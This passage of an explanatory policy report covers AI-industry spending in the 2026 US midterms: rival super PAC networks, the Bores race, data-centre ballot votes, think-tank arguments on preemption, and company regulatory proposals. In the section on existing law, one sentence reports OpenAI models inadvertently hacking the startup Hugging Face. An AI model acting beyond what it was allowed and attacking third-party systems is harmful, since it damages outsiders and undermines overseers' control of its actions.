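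The network's payments are also hard to trace. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. The group alleges in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* that they paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide the real suppliers from the public. Each committee sent more than 90% of its spending to one of two Delaware companies, over $10 million in all. Both companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

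By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The complaint concerns the recipients of the money; the super PACs' donors are on the public record. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* raises the possibility that the suppliers wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation.

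### Public First, Anthropic and Meta

Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger rules for AI developers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found it to counter Leading the Future, according to Newsday. Public First has a similar structure, with a nonprofit called Public First Action and two super PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not publish its donors' names, although Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

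Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. News outlets, including Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), reported the first gift as election money. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote of public education and listed positions it shared with the group, such as support for transparency rules for frontier developers and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election.

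The condition limits what Public First Action can do with Anthropic's $40 million, but the money can still help indirectly in elections, because if Anthropic pays for the group's education and policy work, other donors' money is free for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network, according to Sledge. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), the company also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional committee that gives directly to candidates and gets its money from employees, who may each contribute up to $5,000 a year.

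Meta funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and it backs another with Google for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By early 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to state politics, including $20 million for California. That would make it one of the largest spenders in the field, but the $79 million total doesn't include this money because it covers only congressional races.

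Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits linked to the industry before the midterms. This broader estimate covers donations, including Anthropic's, while the $79 million covers spending on particular federal races.

### The race in New York's 12th District

The two networks' biggest fight was over an open House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former engineer at the data company Palantir, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. Leading the Future made him its first target, according to NOTUS, and pledged $10 million to defeat him.

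The network says it supports the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future endorsed after Governor Hochul's amendments had softened it. According to CNBC, the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version than the one that became law. In New York, at least, it opposed stricter regulation rather than all regulation.

Bores's team complained that a committee funded by a co-founder of Palantir was attacking him for having worked at Palantir. In March, when the two sides had spent $2.55 million, each network gave reporters a poll suggesting that its ads were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* concluded that the ads' effect, if any, was still very unclear.

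Estimates of what AI-related committees spent on the Bores race range from $21 million to $27 million. The estimates put spending against Bores at between $8 million and $8.2 million, but differ on spending for him. Sledge, working from FEC records, found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for Bores, but that figure covers all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. By every estimate, the committees spent more to help Bores than to defeat him.

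Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. The network did not publicly celebrate it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be partly true, but Bores also had at least $13 million of friendly advertising, which would have raised any little-known candidate's support.

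Lasher's views on AI are close to those of the man he beat. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not take direction from them, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If Leading the Future spent its $8 million to gain a friendlier vote in Congress, it failed, but it did keep out a legislator who knew the subject well and would probably have led on it. Public First missed its goal too. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

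### Win rates and safe seats

Most of the candidates backed by each network won their primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, two had yet to face voters and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) had concluded in May that AI and crypto groups were largely succeeding in elevating their preferred candidates.

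These records are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because AI committees mostly support incumbents, who usually win. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, roughly the rate expected by chance. A committee can raise its win rate by adding safe seats without changing who sits in Congress.

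White also weighted the results by money and found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had gone to losing causes. This included most of the $64 million that crypto committees spent in a failed effort to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown had been their best-known target to lose in 2024, so his win made their spending less threatening to other politicians, as well as hurting their record.

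### The general election

AI committees largely avoided the close races in November. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White found that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, but that figure combines AI committees with the much larger crypto committees and includes competitive primaries.

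Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, and a spokesman for Conway said the investor regretted donating to it. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their support might hurt a candidate more than it helped. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

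The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham. White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, puts it at $4.5 million, over three times as much as any other candidate had received from groups that promote AI. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

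White's list of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November shows that little AI money was spent elsewhere. Nine involved AI committees, and the other three involved only crypto.

| Race | AI committees' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), primary runoff included | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
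| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |
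| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

These sums add up to about $10 million, or an eighth of what AI super PACs spent on the cycle. Leading the Future appears in only two of the nine races. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, accounts for most of the spending in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Both clear wins belong to committees that want more regulation.

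The pattern of defeats is weak evidence of a backlash against AI money in particular. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and almost all the losers in the table are Republicans who faced a national swing against their party. Public First's candidate in Alabama lost in the same way as Leading the Future's in South Carolina. Groups that promote AI had also spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million) by late October, so a good year for Democrats was bound to make their record look worse.

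### State races and data centres

Voters were much clearer about data centres than about candidates backed by AI companies. On 3 November, local ballots in ten states carried 41 measures on data centres, and voters sided against data centres on 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, some of which were only advisory. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned them outright, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

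Opponents of data centres also won statewide offices. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions, and the new agriculture commissioner had promised to support communities fighting projects. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that data centres featured in Texas Democrats' platforms all the way down the ballot. In Ohio, Brown made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign.

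These votes were about electricity, water, noise and land. They show that being seen as an ally of the industry had become a political risk in many places, which made it harder for the industry's committees to help anyone openly. But banning a large data centre does not regulate AI, and the votes do not show that the same people want developers to test frontier models or report incidents.

### Does the threat work even when the candidates lose?

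OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated the remark as an admission of failure. Altman was not a neutral judge, because the spending had just caused a revolt among his staff. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although many Republicans on its side had also lost. Leading the Future bases its claim of success mainly on the primaries. Responding to Bores's defeat, Vlasto said the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

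A better defence of the spending is that it was mainly meant to influence other politicians, not to win seats. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future is signalling that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First is signalling that such people can count on support. If a legislator drops a bill because she has seen what happened to Bores, no vote takes place and no super PAC reports any spending, so the effect would not appear in any figure in this section. A committee could therefore get what it wanted even if it lost most of its close races.

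Some candidates' behaviour fits this account. The New York Times' *How some candidates for the midterms are using social media posts* described candidates who put niche buzzwords on their websites and social media to signal that they wanted support from AI and crypto super PACs. Those candidates changed their messaging before any money arrived. Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, told Axios in May that people want to campaign on these PACs' spending against them, but he voiced doubts about the idea.

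It is hard to find legislators who say this money changed their position on AI, but that proves little, since few politicians would admit it. The closest thing to a test case is New York's RAISE Act. Legislators agreed to weaken it in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future launched and while the super PAC was already attacking one of the act's sponsors. But they did so because Governor Hochul made it a condition of signing, and CNBC's account of the negotiation does not mention any fear of the super PAC.

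Other legislators were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, kept promoting his AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. He attacked AI super PACs by name in his campaign for the state Senate and won his primary in June. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before Michigan elected him to the US Senate. Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which suggests that the network was adapting to Congress's positions at least as much as it was changing them.

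Whether the threat works probably depends on how much voters care about the issue. Piper argues that Fairshake succeeded because most voters pay no attention to crypto, so politicians gained nothing by standing up to the industry, whereas Americans are starting to care intensely about AI. The polling Rogelberg cites only partly supports this. Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Testing and reporting duties for frontier developers are more obscure than AI in general, and far more obscure than a local data centre. A legislator could therefore feel safe opposing a data centre and still decide that a frontier safety bill was not worth a fight with a rich opponent.

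Fear of Leading the Future's money can help explain only what legislators did, or decided not to do, from August 2025 onwards. The network did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when Trump revoked Biden's order, or when the federal moratorium failed. The threat was probably strongest in the first half of 2026, when the network still had most of its fund and Bores had not yet shown how much support an attack could attract for its target.

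## What do think tanks, trade groups and advertising campaigns argue against frontier regulation, and who funds them?

Companies that want lighter AI rules also pay other organisations to make their case. Trade groups write to legislators, research institutes publish papers, and advocacy nonprofits buy advertisements. Some of these organisations depend on AI companies for money, while others opposed technology regulation long before AI companies had much to spend on politics. Money that arrived in 2025 can't have produced an argument that a scholar was already making in 2014, though it may have helped that argument reach more people.

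### The organisations and their money

The trade groups have the clearest ties to the industry. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. NetChoice and TechNet also represent technology companies. Andreessen Horowitz, Google and OpenAI back Chamber of Progress, according to a WIRED article quoted in Briefly's *Trump Takes Aim at State AI Laws in Draft Executive Order*. Andreessen Horowitz also backs the American Innovators Network, a coalition that lobbies for startups, and the firm publishes legal papers under its own name. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind. It supported a moratorium on state AI rules, according to S&P Global (2025).

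Issue advertisers try to reach voters directly. Facebook, now Meta, provided early funding for the American Edge Project, which warns in its advertisements that regulating American technology companies would help China. Build American AI, the nonprofit that Leading the Future's main super PAC helped fund, campaigns for a single national framework for AI.

The Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute favour free markets in general. As nonprofits, they do not have to name their donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of their income comes from AI companies. Their outlook is older than the AI boom, however. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) still draws on *Permissionless Innovation*, a 2014 book in which Adam Thierer, now at R Street, argued against letting fear of worst cases guide technology policy. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group the Koch brothers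 founded in 2004, also predates the AI boom. It organised a letter asking Congress for temporary preemption, which the Abundance Institute and Alliance for the Future also signed (*AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

A long record does not prove independence, because a company can fund people who already agree with it. But these institutes do not all take the position that suits the industry best. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for Cato after the midterms, called for light-touch regulation that addresses "core concerns", which is more than a moratorium would do.

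### The cost of a patchwork

The most common argument is that 50 different sets of state rules make AI expensive to build and sell. This argument predates the AI super PACs. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) called for federal preemption eight days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) set out Andreessen Horowitz's detailed case against state AI rules that affect people in other states. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so one state's rule can change the product for everyone. Developers who publish their models openly have even less choice, because they can't control where other people use them. The paper argues that the version of New York's RAISE Act legislators had passed by then could make a developer elsewhere liable because someone else had built a New York service on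 its model, even if the developer had prohibited use in the state. AI agents, which carry out tasks for people across many websites, could face a similar problem. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) warns that agents would be less useful if each state had its own rule on when they must disclose what they are.

Colorado's governor and attorney general, both Democrats, also complained that a patchwork of state laws would make it hard to build a strong technology sector, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

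The evidence on what conflicting state AI rules cost businesses is thin. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI rules, and that a third may scale back. These are owners' expectations, published by a group that was campaigning for a moratorium. Crenshaw also mentions a California privacy rule on algorithms with a projected cost of more than half a billion dollars. But that is the cost of one demanding rule, and companies would still pay it if Congress adopted the same rule nationally, so it doesn't measure the extra cost of complying with differences between states.

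Those differences are small so far for frontier developers, because the California and New York laws are closely aligned. The patchwork argument is stronger for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, where a state like Colorado can impose its own detailed duties. Even there, it supports uniform rules, which could be strict. A moratorium with no federal standard would also end the patchwork, but it would leave no AI-specific rules at all.

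*The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written by Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers, argues that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. If so, the firm's claim that the costs of these laws outweigh their benefits is also hard to support.

### CCIA's $600 billion

In November 2025, while Congress was considering using the annual defence bill to override state AI laws, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

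About $39 billion of this comes from cheaper contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He uses an estimate from CCIA's own research that AI tools make the workers who use them 15% more productive, and he assumes that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a productivity gain of 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

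The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Wagener starts from a projection by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. Federal revenue is usually about 17.3% of GDP, so the extra tax would reach $114 billion in 2035 and total $561 billion over the decade.

Wagener credits preemption with all of the growth that Penn Wharton estimated would come from AI. The calculation therefore holds only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state AI laws remained in force. If preemption accounted for half of the growth, the tax revenue would fall to about $281 billion and the total to about $320 billion.

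Attributing half of AI's effect on GDP to preemption is still generous, because in Wagener's own procurement estimate preemption raises adoption by only 20%. If preemption likewise accounted for a fifth of the GDP effect, the total would be about $151 billion.

| Version (all figures in $ billion) | Procurement | Tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, May 2025 | 65 | 204 | 269 |
| CCIA, November 2025 | 39 | 561 | 600 |
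| November, with the tax gain halved | 39 | 281 | 320 |
| November, with both parts halved | 20 | 281 | 300 |
| November, with a fifth of the tax gain | 39 | 112 | 151 |

The total had more than doubled in six months. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published that May, had put the savings at up to $269 billion. Wagener then lowered the productivity gain from 25% to 15%, which reduced the procurement savings, but he also switched to a different growth projection and let the gains from faster growth compound over the decade. The compounding is reasonable. However, both versions attribute all of AI's growth to preemption, and neither subtracts the cost of any harm that state laws might prevent or separates frontier regulation from other kinds of AI law.

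### Startups and incumbents

Compliance has fixed costs, such as hiring a lawyer, that weigh more heavily on a small company than a large one. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law passed, while large companies' fell by less than 5%. Dickinson also expects rules to favour incumbents because a large company has more reason to get involved in writing them. It gains or loses a lot from the details of a rule, while the effect on everyone else is spread thinly. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry instead of the public.

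Europe's privacy law is a poor comparison for frontier regulation because it covers small businesses as well as large ones. The amended RAISE Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The House's FRONTIER Act covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast. Very few startups would meet either test.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a better version of the objection. Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, points out that a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller firms as the frontier advances. Thresholds can also miss important models, and Ball notes that many would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to additional training after the main training run. Ball would rather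 regulate frontier companies than individual models, which New York's revenue test partly does.

The trade groups' behaviour also weakens this argument. If state AI rules protected Amazon, Google and Meta from competition, a trade group that lobbies for them would have less reason to fight those rules. The theory of capture also applies to federal preemption, since large companies have just as much reason to shape a law that overrides state rules.

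The argument works better against a 2026 proposal by AI companies, which asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies' position, whatever its safety benefits.

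### The race with China

Opponents of regulation argue that American rules slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on. They say that leadership in AI brings economic and military power, and that a country that falls behind may not catch up. Thierer told a House committee that overzealous European regulation and excessive state mandates would together "undercut our nation’s efforts to stay ahead of China".

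This argument holds only if a rule would slow the leading developers enough to matter. A licensing system or a long compulsory test before release might do that. A duty to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents is much less likely to, because a company can do both without delaying a model. The argument's proponents rarely estimate the size of the effect. CCIA, for example, lists beating China among the benefits of preemption, but its $600 billion calculation does not measure that benefit.

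### Whether existing law is enough

Dickinson gives the fullest defence of the view that existing law covers AI's harms, arguing that people have repeatedly greeted new technologies, from the printing press to video games, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. On this view, the law already deals with fraud, negligence, defamation and breach of contract, whatever tools people use. Dickinson also argues that judges can apply existing law to the facts of each case, while legislators have to guess how a technology will develop and then struggle to update their rules. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, adds that a moratorium on AI-specific laws would still let states pass technology-neutral ones.

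This is persuasive for familiar harms like fraud but weaker for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster. General law also rarely requires a developer to publish its safety plans or report a near miss.

Ball shares Dickinson's distrust of central regulators but concludes that policing uses of AI is "insufficient to meet the challenges at hand". Some tasks fall mainly to the developer, such as checking training data for security flaws or giving the government a model to test before release. Ball instead proposes a voluntary system in which government-supervised private bodies certify developers. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse of a model, so Ball would give up part of the existing law that Dickinson relies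 on.

A case in Florida may test how far existing law reaches. The state's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A win would show that courts can regulate model development without a new AI statute, but a single judge would then set rules for a frontier developer, which would give the industry little of the predictability it says it wants. Some members of Congress evidently think existing powers are inadequate. After OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, legislators from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

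### From a company paper to an executive order

One argument can be clearly traced into federal policy. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. On 2 September 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy argued that several state AI measures, including the RAISE Act, might breach the doctrine by imposing costs outside the state that far outweighed any benefit inside it. Thierer cited their paper in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that month.

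A draft executive order leaked in November proposed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* noted that this closely resembled Andreessen Horowitz's idea. On 2 December the American Innovators Network released a legal memo with a similar argument, *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025). Trump signed the final version, Order 14365, nine days later. Published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it includes the commerce argument and also cites the burden on startups and the race with "adversaries".

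The resemblance could also come from shared belief. The Regulatory Review had published an academic version of the argument a week before Andreessen Horowitz published its own. The Cato Institute welcomed the order's use of the Commerce Clause and pointed to its own work from earlier in 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, presumed that the draft referred to Andreessen Horowitz's argument, but noted that several commentators had raised it in recent months.

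Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, also called the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the state laws that the draft named. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Bullock reads that decision as generally protecting a state law unless the law deliberately favours in-state businesses over outsiders. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* likewise describes the order as at odds with how the doctrine has evolved. Perault and Ramaswamy respond that six of the nine justices wanted to keep an older test that weighs a law's burdens against its benefits. They also cite a 2025 federal appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law for controlling sales outside the state.

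xAI's complaint against Colorado's AI Act invoked the Commerce Clause, but when the Justice Department joined the lawsuit in April 2026, its complaint relied on equal protection instead, as Cooper and colleagues describe. It alleged that the act forced developers to discriminate by race and sex, which was closer to Trump's campaign against diversity programmes than to anything in the Andreessen Horowitz paper. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado's law was still at the centre of a federal proposal on ideological bias in July, after the state had repealed it.

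Andreessen Horowitz probably influenced the choice of legal argument more than the decision to oppose state laws. In July 2025, before the paper appeared, the White House had proposed limiting funds for states with burdensome AI rules. No public document shows that the people who drafted the order used the paper.

The moratorium on state AI laws can be traced more directly to a think tank. Thierer proposed the idea on the R Street Institute's website in 2024, according to the institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. In April 2025, he sent it to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Thierer 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The committee then advanced a ten-year moratorium, which the House passed that spring. Thierer held his views long before the AI companies' political spending,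 so conviction explains the proposal better than money does. Industry support may still help explain why Congress took it up.

Similar wording can also describe different policies. In February 2025 Perault wanted regulators to "stay far away from AI model development", according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). A bipartisan House draft in 2026 would have barred states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. But the draft would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so it would have moved regulation of model development to the federal government instead of ending it.

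### What companies tell regulators

Federal agencies invite anyone to comment in writing before they make rules. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets, the public files in which agencies collect responses to a proposal or question. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

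Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. In documents of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade groups and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

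These results count against the idea that companies flood regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. They are harder to interpret for the industry as a whole, because trade associations often represent the same companies. Trade groups and coalitions cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies make informal arguments and their associations cite the law.

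Counting citations misses technical claims that a company makes without a source. The researchers also removed reports and other material attached to comments, where a company might put its most detailed evidence. They did not measure how agencies used the evidence that commenters supplied. Earlier research that they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If that is also true for AI, the evidence cited in businesses' comments is unlikely to be the reason.

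## Is the industry's money all on one side?

AI companies spend money on both sides of the argument over regulating frontier AI. Anthropic wants Congress to require outside checks on the most capable models and create a way to block dangerous ones, while Meta opposes any review before release. Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China, and Anthropic wants the government to stop such sales. Several companies also changed their requests between 2025 and 2026.

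### What the companies asked for

In August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were all pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Amodei (2025) also preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had opposed the ten-year moratorium because it offered no federal alternative. Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in the meantime.

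By the summer of 2026, most of the large developers had published plans for federal oversight. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of that in the California and New York laws. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it.

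Anthropic offered legislators several enforcement options. An agency might fine a developer, ban further releases until the developer fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Congress could limit those powers by making the agency go to court first. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" preemption, and only after Congress had passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

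OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for mandatory testing. CAISI, the federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release once it had the staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. The proposal is very different from Sam Altman's position in May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. But in 2023 he had suggested a licensing agency to the Senate.

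In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that the testing requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws quickly, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, which could leave a period with neither state rules nor a working federal replacement.

OpenAI wants states to copy one another's AI laws until Congress acts. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the California, New York and Illinois laws but argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A Massachusetts proposal went further than those laws by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's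 *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Google would give the job to a new organisation that the industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers would certify their own models before releasing significantly more capable ones, and that auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own procedures.

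Meta's plan gives the government early access instead of a review. Mark Zuckerberg offered to share partly trained models and lend technical staff during training, but argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in his essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Microsoft's most detailed proposal dates from 2023, when it asked for a regulator that would license powerful models and the data centres used to train them, so its position in the table may be out of date.

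Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have different commercial interests from the model developers. Nvidia earns money from every developer that buys its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt, and called for federal regulation instead. He also opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, publicly backed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and has focused on stopping state AI laws.

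In the table, "unclear" means that the company has made no prominent proposal on the subject.

| Company | Federal testing | State laws | Preemption | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory, with outside evaluators and a way to block models | Backed SB 53 | Only after a strong federal law, and only on the same functions | Tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Compulsory, without power to block | Wants states to match California, New York and Illinois | Supported the 2025 moratorium; now wants a federal framework first | Tighter controls |
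| Google | Self-certification to an industry-funded body under federal supervision | Lobbied to block them in 2025 | No explicit position in 2026 | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Federal licences (2023 proposal) | Criticises the patchwork | Unclear | Backed the GAIN AI Act |
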